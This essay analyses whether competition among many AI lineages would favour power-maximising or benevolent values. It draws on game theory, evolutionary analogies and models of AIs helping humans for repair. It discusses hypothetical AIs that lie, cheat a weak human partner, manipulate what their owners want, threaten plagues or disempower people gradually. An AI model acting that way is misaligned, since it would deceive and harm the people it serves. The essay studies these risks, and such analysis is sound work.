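If all the colonists wanted something other than speed, they would all gain by agreeing to travel more slowly. But they would have to agree early, because it is hard to see who could enforce a treaty against a seed moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) says that the kinds of colonists who fill the frontier will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour "during a crucial era".

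Hanson's model also explains how the chance of an agreement could disappear. It assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, and that colonies are free to act on them. After enough generations, the colonists at the front would be those who valued whatever kept them there, so they would no longer be racing reluctantly. Even descendants who fell behind would try to catch up rather than stay and build a lasting civilisation, if they had kept their ancestors' preferences.

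The amount of selection depends on the length of the journeys. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops and so go through many generations, whereas those in a model of long-range settlement go through few, which leaves less time for selection. The paper also asks whether even very aggressive colonists would leave significant resources behind. In Hanson's model they do, because colonists in a hurry have no use for resources that can't support rapid growth. He compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks.

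Slower colonists might then use what was left. Hanson notes that a second wave from the same origin, travelling at 79% of the speed of the first, would cover about half as much volume. Its members would have been under less pressure to give up everything else for speed, though Hanson doesn't claim they would have better values.

### A rival that enjoys the race

Carlsmith began his talk by calling power-maximisers "locusts", then regretted the word because it makes them sound like pests. He imagines one reaching a new galaxy and burning all of it to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maker would consider this a terrible waste of material for paperclips and would gladly sign a treaty against it. The power-maximiser would refuse because it wants to burn galaxies.

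In the table below, the benevolent lineage has the same numbers as in the arms race, and only its rival has changed. Each lineage can now conserve a galaxy or burn it for speed.

| | Power-maximiser: conserve | Power-maximiser: burn |
|---|---|---|
| **Benevolent lineage: conserve** | 3, 1 | 0, 4 |
| **Benevolent lineage: burn** | 4, 0 | 1, 3 |

Both lineages burn, just as both armed before, but this time no other outcome is better for both. If both conserved, the benevolent lineage would gain 2 and the power-maximiser would lose 2, so the power-maximiser would have no reason to sign a treaty, however trustworthy the parties are. Refusing to join the race on principle doesn't help either, because one side's restraint wouldn't persuade the other. Carlsmith compares this to cooperating with a leopard.

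Carlsmith may be too quick to rule out a bargain. If mutual restraint were worth 6 to the benevolent lineage instead of 3, it could give its rival 3 in exchange for conserving. The benevolent lineage would keep 3 instead of the 1 it gets from burning, and the power-maximiser would have 4 instead of 3. But the transfer would have to be something a power-maximiser values, such as energy or territory, so each one would make the power-maximiser stronger in the next negotiation.

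Carlsmith admits that his argument is slightly unfair, because he chose a rival whose goal is what everyone else wants to avoid. It would be astonishing if good values could match every possible rival, so imagining one that beats them proves little. The argument also leaves open how likely such a rival is to arise and survive.

Carlsmith thinks competition pushes agents towards seeking power for its own sake. An AI may begin by wanting money to protect children and gradually come to want the money itself. If that makes it a better competitor, selection will favour the change, so the population can move towards power-maximisers without anyone designing one. He reports the philosopher Nick Land's view that capitalism already tends this way.

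### Other handicaps

Moral constraints are a handicap, because a decent agent won't lie and steal whenever that helps it compete, as a paperclip maker would. Nor can it postpone keeping its promises the way it can postpone buying music. Carlsmith notes that the strategy-stealing assumption comes from a tradition that judges actions by their results, which makes it natural to picture competitors doing the same things for different ends. People who also care about how they act have less reason to believe the assumption. The handicap is smaller when most agents are honest, because they can punish theft.

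The most competitive strategy might also involve tyranny or suffering. If the cheapest workforce were one that suffered, a benevolent lineage would have to do harm to keep up. Liberal societies have competed well for about a century, but Carlsmith warns that this is very little evidence about all possible political systems. According to Schaeffer, another speaker at the workshop argued that a harmless-looking technology can make people worse off by giving an advantage to institutions that limit welfare. Schaeffer couldn't tell whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. The mechanism is at least possible, since an institution can become more competitive without becoming better for the people in it.

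Benevolent AIs may also have to protect fragile humans. A paperclip maker could threaten to release an engineered plague or destroy the ecosystems people depend on, and its rivals couldn't make the same threat. Christiano notes that machines depend on fragile things too, including complicated infrastructure, so the advantage could go the other way. But an AI that aims to do what a particular person wants has a special weakness, because it needs that person alive and able to think. He suggests that AIs could put people in cold storage in an emergency and revive them later, though most people would hate a world where that was necessary.

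If an AI does whatever its owner wants, a rival can take control of it without killing anyone, by changing what the owner wants. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under strict controls, but Christiano expects many to find that too great a sacrifice. A simple ideology such as "maximize the complexity of the universe" might also win converts faster than a subtle one, and people with subtle values couldn't copy this strategy without changing what they believe. Christiano thinks the problem of persuasion could become important even before AIs are powerful.

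Preventing value drift puts an agent at a disadvantage only against rivals that don't mind if their own values drift. Carlsmith imagines such a rival, which lets its successors value whatever they like.

Some rivals may do well because they never stop to think. An agent that reflects may discover that its strategy causes terrible suffering and give it up, while a rival that doesn't reflect carries on, even if it would have been horrified by what it was doing. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Carlsmith's talk gives the example of a race to launch space probes, in which anyone who wanted to think first about where the probes should go and what they should do there would start late.

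Recklessness can also help in negotiations. Christiano describes a group with 1% of the world's resources that threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. Those who hold the other 99% can't use this strategy because they have far more to lose. He has no firm view on how serious the problem is.

Each of these handicaps depends on the rival. A paperclip maker with strict rules about honesty would be no freer to lie than we are, and one that had to protect fragile creatures of its own would be just as vulnerable. Carlsmith also doubts that competitiveness can be measured on a single scale, since a shark would beat a gorilla in water but lose to it on land. Good values could therefore survive in some environments and lose in others.

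### Whether distance would protect anyone

A benevolent lineage that reached a thousand stars before its rivals might be able to keep them, because stars are very far apart and an attacker has to carry everything it needs across the gap. If a small part of a star's resources were enough to hold it against a much larger attacking force, power-maximisers could use up their own stars but couldn't take anyone else's, and the lineage could spend the rest of its resources on whatever it liked.

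If attack were easier than defence, every lineage would have to stay armed. No treaty could end the arms race, because a power-maximiser would want to build weapons anyway. The other lineages could therefore never safely divert resources from weapons to things they value, such as music.

Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that defence has the advantage in space, and their confidence surprises him. The Effective Altruism Forum commenter puts the chance at perhaps 80%, and concludes that leaving power-maximisers completely unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The commenter agrees that serious precautions would be necessary if defence lacked a large enough advantage, and that people should also take them while they are unsure.

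The 20% figure assumes that power-maximisers destroy everything if attack is easier and nothing if defence is easier. The second assumption is doubtful, because strong defences protect stars that someone already holds but don't stop power-maximisers from reaching empty ones first. If they took half the stars that way, the expected loss would be 60%, since half the value would be lost in the 80% of cases where defence is easier and all of it in the other 20%. The estimate depends on how much faster power-maximisers expand as well as on how well they fight. They may gain hardly anything if a probe that carries good values is only a trillionth slower, but a great deal if burning whole galaxies makes them noticeably faster.

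Even strong defences might not be enough. The largest structures around a star could be easy targets because they can't dodge. The commenter also mentions vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which empty space collapses to a lower-energy state and destroys everything the collapse reaches. If an agent with few resources could start it, every part of space would need policing.

Most of the other handicaps don't depend on war in space. An AI society would probably begin on Earth, where rivals share power grids and networks and a plague can cross an ocean in a day. Distance could protect good values only if they lasted long enough for agents that held them to leave Earth.

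### Limiting competition

Where good values really are a handicap, Carlsmith sees one standard remedy, which is to limit competition by preventing dangerous rivals from arising, or at least from growing large enough to matter. This could include a ban on creating power-maximisers, or limits on settling space, reproduction and growth, new technology, or weapons. He thinks the best futures would require a good deal of this, at least against power-maximisers, although he is not certain that a world full of them would be worthless.

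While power-maximisers have only 1% of the world's resources, everyone else can outlaw them, but once they have half, a ban means war. A limit that applied only to power-maximisers could leave everyone else free to compete and to want different things. At the talk, an audience member suggested allowing any values except power-maximising ones. Carlsmith replied that this would help if only a narrow range of values were dangerous, but that someone would still have to check the other possible handicaps one by one.

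Carlsmith isn't sure that effective limits are possible. Like Bostrom's global policy, they would have to cover everyone who could become a serious rival. They would also have to work inside whatever body enforced them, because its departments, officials and AIs would compete with one another too. A department that put its own budget first might outgrow the others, and a world government could drift towards maximising power even without an outside rival. The limits also couldn't reach aliens, so a civilisation that had restrained itself might lose to one that hadn't, though he guesses that life is too rare for us ever to meet any.

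Even if effective limits are possible, they may be terrible, because limits that protect good values could also protect a tyranny. A body strong enough to stop any new kind of agent from growing could do the same to its opponents and justify it by calling them power-maximisers. Carlsmith compares the people who would impose such limits to Cronus, the god who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him.

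A society can stagnate without a tyrant. Guilds and monopolies have often kept out newcomers simply because the incumbents were comfortable, and a world that banned risky new minds might also lose most of its exploration and learning. Carlsmith wants people's values to keep developing as they reflect, so a rule that froze those values would destroy some of what it was meant to protect. But a rule that let values develop would have to distinguish growth from value drift.

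People who propose limits on competition usually imagine the version they would choose themselves, but Carlsmith warns that they might get a much worse one, run by incompetent officials or based on a mistake. Despite its faults, competition corrects some mistakes, because communities that reason badly about the world normally lose ground to those that reason better. If the rules guaranteed a community's share of the future whatever it believed, it could keep putting enormous resources into projects that nobody would want on reflection.

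## The argument that competition produces values like ours

Competition has produced human values once already. For most of our species' history people lived close to starvation, and those who loved their children, made friends and resented cheats tended to leave more descendants. Millidge started from this history in a talk at a San Diego workshop in December 2025, suggesting that if competition led to friendship among apes, it might lead to something similar among machines. The text appeared a month later on LessWrong, a discussion forum about AI and rationality, as *When does competition lead to recognisable values?* (2026).

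Millidge calls a future under a singleton "AI monotheism" and a future of many competing AIs "AI polytheism". He says nobody has much idea how polytheism would turn out, and in a companion post, *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), he calls his own ideas about it "highly speculative".

### Why one kind of plankton hasn't taken over the sea

Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* predicts that AIs which copy themselves quickly would compete until they all wanted nothing but growth. Millidge checks this prediction against the ocean, where competition is already that harsh. Plankton that live on sunlight multiply until there is barely enough for each, in water that is much the same for miles around. The sea still contains an enormous variety of plankton, whereas a single super-plankton should have replaced the rest long ago if harsh competition left only one winner.

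Millidge gives several reasons. Improving any one trait tends to bring smaller and smaller gains, so a species can't get far ahead of the rest by perfecting one thing. Energy is limited, and a cell that uses more of it for armour has less for growth, so different species settle on different compromises. A new species also creates openings for others, which can eat it or live on its waste. In an AI society, a lineage that made chips would likewise create work for a lineage that insured chip factories.

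Diminishing returns are also why Millidge expects many AIs instead of one. A machine that redesigned itself could leave all its rivals behind only if each gain in intelligence made the next gain at least as large. He thinks most real-world returns diminish, but he offers no measurements to show that returns in AI research do too.

His last reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's fitness depends on how common it is. As one species spreads, others gain more by specialising against it, so its advantage shrinks and rare species with unrelated strategies do better. Millidge compares this to politics, where weaker parties band together against anyone who is about to take over.

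Frequency dependence could change the result of the earlier race between a lineage that grows by 10% a cycle and one that spends on its values and grows by 9%. That calculation kept both rates fixed. Suppose instead that the faster lineage loses 0.02 percentage points of growth for each percentage point of the world's resources it holds, because more rivals study its weaknesses. Once it holds half the resources, its growth has fallen to 9% and the two lineages stay level, so the spending lineage can keep its music indefinitely. But if the faster lineage lost only 0.005 points for each percentage point it held, it would still be growing by 9.5% when it held nearly everything, and the spending lineage's share would keep dwindling.

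This kind of selection protects whatever is rare, so it would help a rare power-maximiser as much as a rare lover of music. The variety of plankton in the ocean is good evidence against Alexander's prediction that everything becomes identical, but many kinds of AI could all be indifferent to anything we care about. Plankton species differ only in how they multiply. Millidge admits that they presumably have no values at all, and he bases his case for human-like values on animals that want things.

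### Where affection and anger came from

Millidge thinks most human values have an obvious origin, though people on LessWrong often treat them as an arbitrary list that someone would have to write into a machine. A group whose members help one another can beat individuals who fight alone, and affection and friendship gave our ancestors allies when they were in trouble. Play and curiosity led them to try unfamiliar things and so to keep learning. Anger made them punish anyone who broke an agreement, and a sense of fairness helped them judge when to be angry. Millidge even defends envy, since agents who resent a very powerful neighbour may stop him before he can dominate them. Many other mammals have similar drives.

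Kindness, duty, honour and justice are more abstract, and children have to learn them. Millidge thinks societies developed and taught these ideas because they helped large numbers of people cooperate. He says the same of liberalism, which lets people who disagree about religion work together. None of these values seems to require a human body, so AIs might develop them independently, as birds and bats did with wings. Language models also learn about these values from human writing, which gives them a head start.

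Alexander argues that spare resources, or "slack", let people keep values that don't help them compete. Millidge replies that without competitive pressure, traits drift at random, and most random changes produce things that nobody values. One LessWrong commenter agrees with Millidge about slack but denies that competition is any better. The commenter holds that no natural force systematically produces goodness, a view they associate with Carlsmith's phrase "deep atheism".

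*Earth A Status Report*, a reply to Alexander on the blog Overcoming Bias, is more optimistic about the record. Competition has governed life on Earth for four billion years, and animals with brains for at least half a billion. The post judges that, on average, those animals' lives and about a hundred billion human lives have been worth living. The average for animals is open to doubt, because so many starve or get eaten soon after birth. Bostrom's point about lucky planets also applies, because someone could write the report only on a planet where evolution had gone fairly well. Still, the record refutes the claim that harsh competition always destroys everything of value.

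### Six conditions for cooperation

Competition rewards cooperation only in certain circumstances, and Millidge names six. The agents need roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them. They need to gain from dealing with one another. There has to be some cheating to guard against, because much of human morality exists to prevent it. Agents must be able to remember how others have behaved, and to communicate. Finally, they can't have unlimited computing power. Millidge sees a rule like "don't steal" as a summary of many calculations about what happens to thieves, and an agent that could redo every calculation each time wouldn't need the summary.

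Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to show why memory matters. Two agents each choose whether to cooperate or to defect, meaning cheat the other. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. As in the arms race, two agents who meet only once will both defect.

Now suppose that after each round there is a probability *d* that they will meet again. Each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. An agent that always cooperates can expect a total of

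3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3 / (1 − *d*).

An agent that defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which comes to

5 + *d* / (1 − *d*).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

*d* ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2.

The agents don't have to like each other or meet many times to cooperate. Cooperation can work even when the chance of another round is one half, which means they can expect only two rounds in all. But they mustn't know which round is the last. If they did, both would defect in it, so neither would have anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Millidge points out that AIs that never die might have no last round.

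Punishing for ever is harsh, because a single mistake ends cooperation. Millidge prefers forgiving tit-for-tat. An agent playing tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. In the transcript of the talk it starts by not cooperating, which must be a slip. The forgiving version lets some defections pass, so that one mistake doesn't set off endless retaliation. Milder punishment works only if the agents expect a longer relationship. Against ordinary tit-for-tat, an agent could alternate between defecting and cooperating and get 5 and 0 in turn, which would beat steady cooperation unless the chance of another round were at least two thirds. No strategy is best against every opponent, although Millidge calls the forgiving one optimal.

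Cooperation also depends on catching cheats. If the victim notices a defection only with probability *q*, and punishes forever when it does, cooperation requires *d* to be at least 1 / (1 + *q*). That means a two-thirds chance of another round if the victim notices half of all defections, and about a 91% chance if it notices a tenth.

### A partner too weak to punish

The threshold of one half depends on the defector getting only 1 per round after its victim stops cooperating. A stronger agent might do better than that, perhaps by finding another partner. If it gets *P* in each later round, cooperation requires

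*d* ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − *P*).

| What the stronger agent gets per round after its partner stops cooperating | Chance of another round needed to keep it honest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 |
| 2.5 | 4/5 |
| 3 or more | No chance short of certainty is enough |

An AI that cheated a human bookkeeper might be able to replace him the same day with a machine that did the work as well. It would then lose nothing when he left, so even expecting to deal with him thousands more times would give it no reason to be honest.

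Other AIs might punish an AI that robs humans because they worry it would rob them next. Or they might see no connection, just as a bank lends to a pig farmer without asking how he treats the pigs. One commenter suspects that competition has produced goodness mainly among humans of similar power, and finds our treatment of other animals discouraging.

Millidge notes that an AI can be more powerful than any other single agent but not more powerful than all of them together. Such an AI would still need allies, so he expects coalitions to matter. But a coalition gains little from members who add nothing to its strength. Equal power among AIs therefore protects them from one another, but protects humans only if some of the AIs already care about humans or need them.

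### Reading minds, copying and merging

AIs might meet some of Millidge's conditions better than people do. They could remember every deal for centuries and share their internal states directly, while humans have to put thoughts into words. They could also inspect one another's code. Two AIs that did this might cooperate even if they met only once, for example if each ran a program that cooperated only with exact copies of itself.

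If inspection worked perfectly, though, nobody could cheat, and AIs might have no use for values that exist because people can cheat, such as loyalty, honour and anger at traitors. Millidge thinks it could be a good thing if these values disappeared. But that society would be very cooperative and have fewer human-like values, which counts against the claim that cooperation preserves them.

Gains from trade could shrink too. Most people want many things, so almost any two of them have something to exchange. An AI that wanted only paperclips and another that wanted only staples would have less to trade, and because neither would age, a conflict between them over steel could last a very long time. Agents in different star systems would also find it hard to negotiate or check on each other, because even the nearest star is more than four light-years away.

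Copying weakens reputation, because an AI that cheats can start a copy of itself under a new name, and the copy has no record unless others can tell which lineage it belongs to. An AI that can copy itself also needs friends less. A human in trouble has to rely on people who like her, whereas an AI with enough chips can make more of itself. One commenter compares this to a zombie horde making more zombies, and thinks copying and merging would work better than friendship for getting things done.

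Two AIs merge when they combine into one that pursues both sets of goals. Suppose a paperclip maker has 99 units of resources and a staple maker has 1, and each spends a tenth of its resources on guarding against the other. If they merge and stop guarding, the combined AI can spend 1 unit on staples instead of 0.9, and 99 on paperclips instead of 89.1. Millidge says in the talk that a mind which doesn't care about paperclips won't join one that does. A commenter corrects him with a similar case in which both sides gain.

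The terms of a merger matter a great deal. Millidge mentions a paper by the AI researcher Andrew Critch on combining goals as a weighted sum. Let *x* be the share of resources that goes to paperclips. If each paperclip or staple matters as much as the last, and the weights match what each side brought, the merged mind maximises

0.99*x* + 0.01(1 − *x*).

It does this by setting *x* to 1 and making no staples at all. If instead the first few of anything matter most, so that value rises with the logarithm of the share, the merged mind maximises

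0.99 log *x* + 0.01 log(1 − *x*),

and the best value of *x* is 0.99, which leaves the staples their 1%. A weak party could therefore agree to a merger, see everyone keep to the agreement, and still end up with nothing. Humans would be a weak party in any such negotiation.

Merged minds might grow very large. Millidge says pharaohs failed to conquer the world partly because they had to send generals, who might want to be pharaoh themselves, and tax collectors, who might keep the taxes. An AI could send copies of itself instead. Minds might then combine as single cells once combined into animals, and the largest might absorb the rest and become a singleton. Millidge thinks this is quite possible. He also imagines minds that join for a while and then separate, as the cells of a slime mould do.

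Even a very large mind could break down from within if one of its parts started multiplying for its own benefit, which Millidge compares to a cancer. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) goes further, arguing that no mind or state can be fully unified because each always contains divisions. If that is right, merging would not end the competition, because selection would continue among the merged mind's parts.

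Millidge hopes that merged minds would need broadly appealing values to attract new members, and that these might resemble liberalism. He also wonders about John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea that people should choose rules for a society without knowing who they will be in it. If AIs adopted this idea, it would protect the weak. But an AI knows that it isn't a human and would need a reason to set that knowledge aside.

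### Other ways to get the same behaviour

Even if AIs need to cooperate, they may not need our reasons for doing it. A commenter who appears to be Charlie Steiner, a physicist by training who writes about how machines might learn values, thinks human values are largely arbitrary. Evolution could have given tool-using, social omnivores instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's, even though both legs are for walking.

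How much this matters depends on how close a resemblance we want. Another commenter describes affection as a spectrum. At one end, an agent merely associates certain companions with good things, such as food. At the other, it has particular feelings when they are near, performs rituals such as grooming, and tries to further their interests within limits set by its culture. Competition might well lead many kinds of agent to the first kind of affection, but it is much less clear why it would lead AIs to the second, which is closer to what people mean by friendship.

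A longer comment argues that Millidge compares friendship with too few alternatives. It draws on a criticism of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Schmidhuber had suggested that an AI with a drive to compress what it perceived would do science and make art. Both activities help with compression, but the AI could do far better by arranging to receive long encrypted strings of zeros and then the decryption key. Similarly, friendship may work better than fighting alone but worse than some strategy that no animal could try.

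Our ancestors couldn't copy themselves, merge or read each other's minds, which is a serious problem for the analogy with evolution. Friendship's success among them is weak evidence of how well it would compete with those options. The argument is most plausible for AIs that are still somewhat like animals, in that they are separate, similar in strength and unable to read each other's minds.

### Caring and habit

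The same comment argues that Millidge treats two distinctions as one. The first is between terminal and instrumental value, here between loving a friend and finding her useful. The second applies only to agents that help a friend because she is useful. Such an agent might work out each time whether helping is worthwhile, or it might have worked this out long ago and now help from habit.

Habits can look like values, but they are easy to drop. As a child, the commenter asked their parents for lifts, and stopped when this no longer made sense. The commenter also used one kind of appointment calendar for five years, then switched when someone suggested a better one. Everyone has thousands of habits and changes them when circumstances change, which doesn't require superintelligence. But a person who cares about a friend doesn't stop caring as soon as the friend is no longer useful.

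An AI that kept its promises from habit would therefore be only slightly safer than one that calculated every time. If betrayal became worthwhile, the calculating AI would betray its allies immediately, and the habitual one might take a little longer to think of it. The commenter doesn't regard either as a real friend. The commenter also thinks a sufficiently strategic AI could do without curiosity, play and anger, because it could work out when to explore or retaliate.

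Competition might sometimes produce real caring. Humans may have evolved to love their friends partly because our ancestors were too bad at calculating to be reliable allies otherwise. AIs may be better at calculating, but Bostrom's untrusted agent has a different reason to change its values: it makes promise-keeping a final goal so that others will deal with it. If AIs could read one another's motives, they might prefer partners who really cared, and lineages that cared would then get more business. The ability to read motives could therefore support some of the values that it would otherwise make unnecessary. But the AIs would still have a commercial reason to care only about partners whose trust they needed.

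Millidge replied in the comments that he mostly agreed with the objection that no natural force reliably produces goodness. He claims only that competition can produce it, and that it did among humans. He still thinks many different societies of agents might arrive at cooperation, but he accepts that this cooperation wouldn't have to involve humans and might not lead to values we think of as good. His argument is therefore that some human-like values might evolve again, which is no assurance about humans or what they care about.

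### Improving the odds

Millidge says he has no good answers about what people should do, but he tentatively suggests giving as many AIs as possible the values people want them to have. Someone will probably build a paperclip maker for fun, but a world full of other AIs would have strong reasons to band together and stop it. Giving AIs good values is more promising than waiting for such values to evolve, because AIs that didn't care about humans would stop a paperclip maker only to protect their own resources. If most of them cared about humans from the start, the same coalition would protect us as well.

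The AIs needn't all have the same values. People already disagree about what AIs should want, and different makers will train them differently. Millidge expects the overlap between the AIs' values to be good enough for humans, provided alignment (getting AIs to want what people intend) succeeds at all. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examines the related question of whether people could do without perfectly aligned AIs if imperfect ones competed.

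Overlapping values would protect much more if a majority of lineages could act on the values it shared than if every lineage had a veto. Suppose there are ten lineages, and each has a 90% chance of acquiring any given human value, independently of the others. The chance that all ten acquire it is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so on average nearly two thirds of human values would be missing from at least one lineage. But the chance that at least six acquire it is over 99%. This calculation assumes that the lineages make different mistakes. If they all learned from the same data by the same methods, all ten might lack the same value, and a majority vote would not restore it.

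Millidge's remaining proposal is to connect humans more closely to AI society through brain-computer interfaces, devices that link a brain directly to a machine. People can now only talk or type, while AIs exchange information far faster. He thinks brains and AIs represent the world in somewhat similar ways, which should make translating between them easier.

Better interfaces would improve communication, but they wouldn't by themselves give people equal power or anything to trade. They might also make it easier for an AI to change what its owner wants, a danger Christiano raises even for ordinary conversation. One commenter was surprised that Millidge ended with this proposal, because the commenter thinks humans would already be dead in the worlds Millidge describes. The commenter argues that people often cooperate when it isn't in their interest, which works well among humans but makes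 us easy for selfish, fast-copying AIs to exploit.

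## When selection favours AIs that help humans

In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day rule the earth and keep people much as we keep horses and dogs. He expected them to be kind masters because they would depend on us. They would need people to feed them, help produce their young and set them right when they were sick. He thought that if mankind died out, the machines would be at least as badly off as the people of Britain would be if all their animals died.

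Butler admitted that this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce without us, and that people were already using machines to build machines. His comparison with livestock is also less reassuring than it seems. A farmer needs a herd, but he keeps each cow only while she is worth feeding, and may then slaughter her for meat. Butler thought that the human practice of eating animals had made the animals happier on the whole, but he still ended his letter by calling on people to destroy every machine immediately.

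Human institutions depend on people in a similar way. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a firm needs workers and customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need has kept states, markets and culture roughly in line with what people want, perhaps more than votes and boycotts have. Even a dictator has to keep his subjects fairly willing to work, and an ideology that kills its followers eventually has no one left to spread it. These limits would disappear if AIs did the work, fought the wars and spread the ideas.

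This could happen without any AI rebelling. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If wages disappeared, much of that spending would too, and firms would produce more for other buyers. Firms that insisted on human managers would lose business to firms that didn't. A government that raised its money from AI profits would have little reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think people might grow richer for a while even while controlling less and less of the economy. Eventually AIs might outbid them for land and energy, and people could be unable to afford necessities even during an economic boom.

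Institutions sometimes serve people whose work they don't need. States pay pensions to people who will never work again, partly because pensioners vote. Votes might protect everyone else in the same way, but Kulveit and colleagues expect political power to follow economic power, because companies can use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion.

Butler's machines and these institutions both have a reason to look after people for as long as they need human help. But an AI society contains many lineages, and one that helps humans may still lose to one that doesn't, even if all of them need humans.

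### Benefits that every lineage shares

Suppose ten lineages of AIs run on a power grid that people maintain. One lineage spends a tenth of its resources on medical care for the engineers. The grid then works so well that every lineage can make twice as many copies with the same resources. The helper makes more copies than before, but still a tenth fewer than each of its nine rivals, which get the same electricity without helping. A bigger benefit wouldn't change this, because all ten would share it. A far-sighted lineage might provide the care anyway, but its share of the population would still shrink.

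Selection favours AIs that help humans only if humans give those AIs something extra in return. In the model that Lo and Zhao (2026) present in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, humans repair the AIs that help them. Hendrycks expects selection to make AIs selfish towards us, but in this model selection would, in some circumstances, make them helpful instead.

### Helping as insurance

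The AIs in a lineage may share the same weights, data centres and power supply, so a single fault can disable all of them. Lo and Zhao assume that such a failure happens with probability *p* in each generation. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which might take three months to a year. After a failure, humans restore some of the AIs, and the lineage may be able to restore some itself.

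In each generation, an AI either helps humans or uses all its resources to copy itself. Helping uses a fraction *c* of its resources. Each member of a lineage helps with probability *f*, which its successors inherit. Lo and Zhao call the helpful action "aligned", whatever the AI's motive.

After a failure, humans try to restore the helpers and leave the rest. They restore each helper with probability *s*, the targeting accuracy, and each non-helper with probability 1 − *s*. At *s* = 1 they make no mistakes, and at *s* = 1/2 they might as well toss a coin. An AI that humans restore leaves *h*ₕ copies, and self-repair adds *h*ₐ copies for every AI in the lineage, helpful or not. When nothing fails, a non-helper leaves *m* copies. The average number of copies per AI is therefore:

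| | Shared failure (probability *p*) | No failure (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps humans** | *s* *h*ₕ + *h*ₐ | *m*(1 − *c*) |
| **Doesn't help** | (1 − *s*) *h*ₕ + *h*ₐ | *m* |

Growth compounds from one generation to the next, so selection favours the *f* with the highest expected logarithmic growth, as in the earlier model of lineages that split their members between two actions. Let *r* = 2*s* − 1, the difference between a helper's chance of restoration and a non-helper's. The lineage's expected growth is then

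*p* log((1 − *s*)*h*ₕ + *h*ₐ + *f* *r* *h*ₕ) + (1 − *p*) log(*m*(1 − *f* *c*)).

Setting the derivative with respect to *f* to zero gives the favoured share of helpful behaviour:

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*h*ₐ/*h*ₕ)/*r*.

Results below 0 count as 0, and those above 1 as 1. The first term is the value of help as insurance, which is higher when failures are common and helping takes few resources. The second term subtracts the repairs that non-helpers get by mistake, and the third subtracts what the lineage can do for itself. If humans choose at random, *r* is zero and the formula no longer applies. Helpers then get nothing extra, so selection favours giving no help.

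Suppose a shared failure happens in 2% of generations and helping uses 10% of an AI's resources. If humans target perfectly and the lineage can't repair itself, the favoured share of helpers is 0.02/0.1, or 20%. A lineage that never helped would make about 2% more copies than the favoured lineage in each ordinary generation, but the first failure would wipe it out. A lineage that always helped would have five times the fraction of its members restored after a failure, but would fall behind the favoured lineage by a factor of about 65 over the 49 or so ordinary generations between failures. The favoured lineage gives up an average of 2% of its resources, which equals the chance of a failure, much as a fair insurance premium equals the expected loss.

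Fairly small changes remove most of the incentive:

| Targeting accuracy | Self-repair as a fraction of human repair | Favoured share of helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 1 | about 0.204 or more | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | about 8% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | about 2% |
| about 0.855 or less | 0 | 0 |

Selection can therefore stop favouring AIs that help humans long before AIs can repair themselves as well as humans can repair them. If humans misjudge more than about one AI in seven, it can also stop while AIs still depend completely on humans.

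Humans could also pay helpers in ordinary times. Suppose a payment increases the number of copies an AI makes by a fraction *B*, and humans target payments as accurately as repairs. Selection then favours helping all the time if *r* × *B* is at least *c*. If helping has a cost of 10%, the payment must be worth at least 10% with perfect targeting (*r* = 1), or 12.5% at an accuracy of 0.9 (*r* = 0.8). Payment is a much stronger incentive than repair because it doesn't depend on rare disasters. But people need something to pay with, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose it as their wages disappear.

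### AIs that can do without human repair

A lineage could insure itself against failure by investing in its own repair systems instead of helping people. Lo and Zhao find that it would do only one of these, whichever produces more repair for the same resources. Helping produces *r* × *h*ₕ / *c* copies after a failure for each unit of resources the lineage gives up. If targeting is perfect and helping takes 10% of the lineage's resources, that is ten times *h*ₕ. If self-repair produces slightly less than this, the lineage in the example helps 20% of the time and invests nothing in self-repair. If self-repair produces slightly more, the lineage stops helping and puts the same 2% of its resources into self-repair.

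Butler's machines depend on us only as long as no machine can repair the others. In an AI society, a lineage might not need its own repair systems, because it could buy repairs from another lineage. That would weaken its incentive to help humans, just as having its own repair systems would.

Humans can also become less useful without any improvement in technology. Suppose a fixed number of human repair crews serves a growing number of AIs. Each AI then gets less human repair, while its capacity for self-repair stays the same. If self-repair starts at a twentieth of human repair and targeting is perfect, the favoured share of help is about 15% at first. After the number of AIs has doubled twice, the share is below 1%, and a third doubling reduces it to zero. The loss is permanent if AIs can keep multiplying without human repair. Otherwise, failures keep reducing their numbers, and help may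 become worthwhile again.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The shortage of repair crews could arise without such progress, because it only requires the AIs to become more numerous. But the kind of repair matters, since a software patch can fix a million AIs as easily as one and so wouldn't become scarce as they multiplied.

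### Who pays for telling helpers apart

Somebody has to check which AIs have helped. If everyone benefits equally from helpful AIs, each person would rather leave the checking to others.

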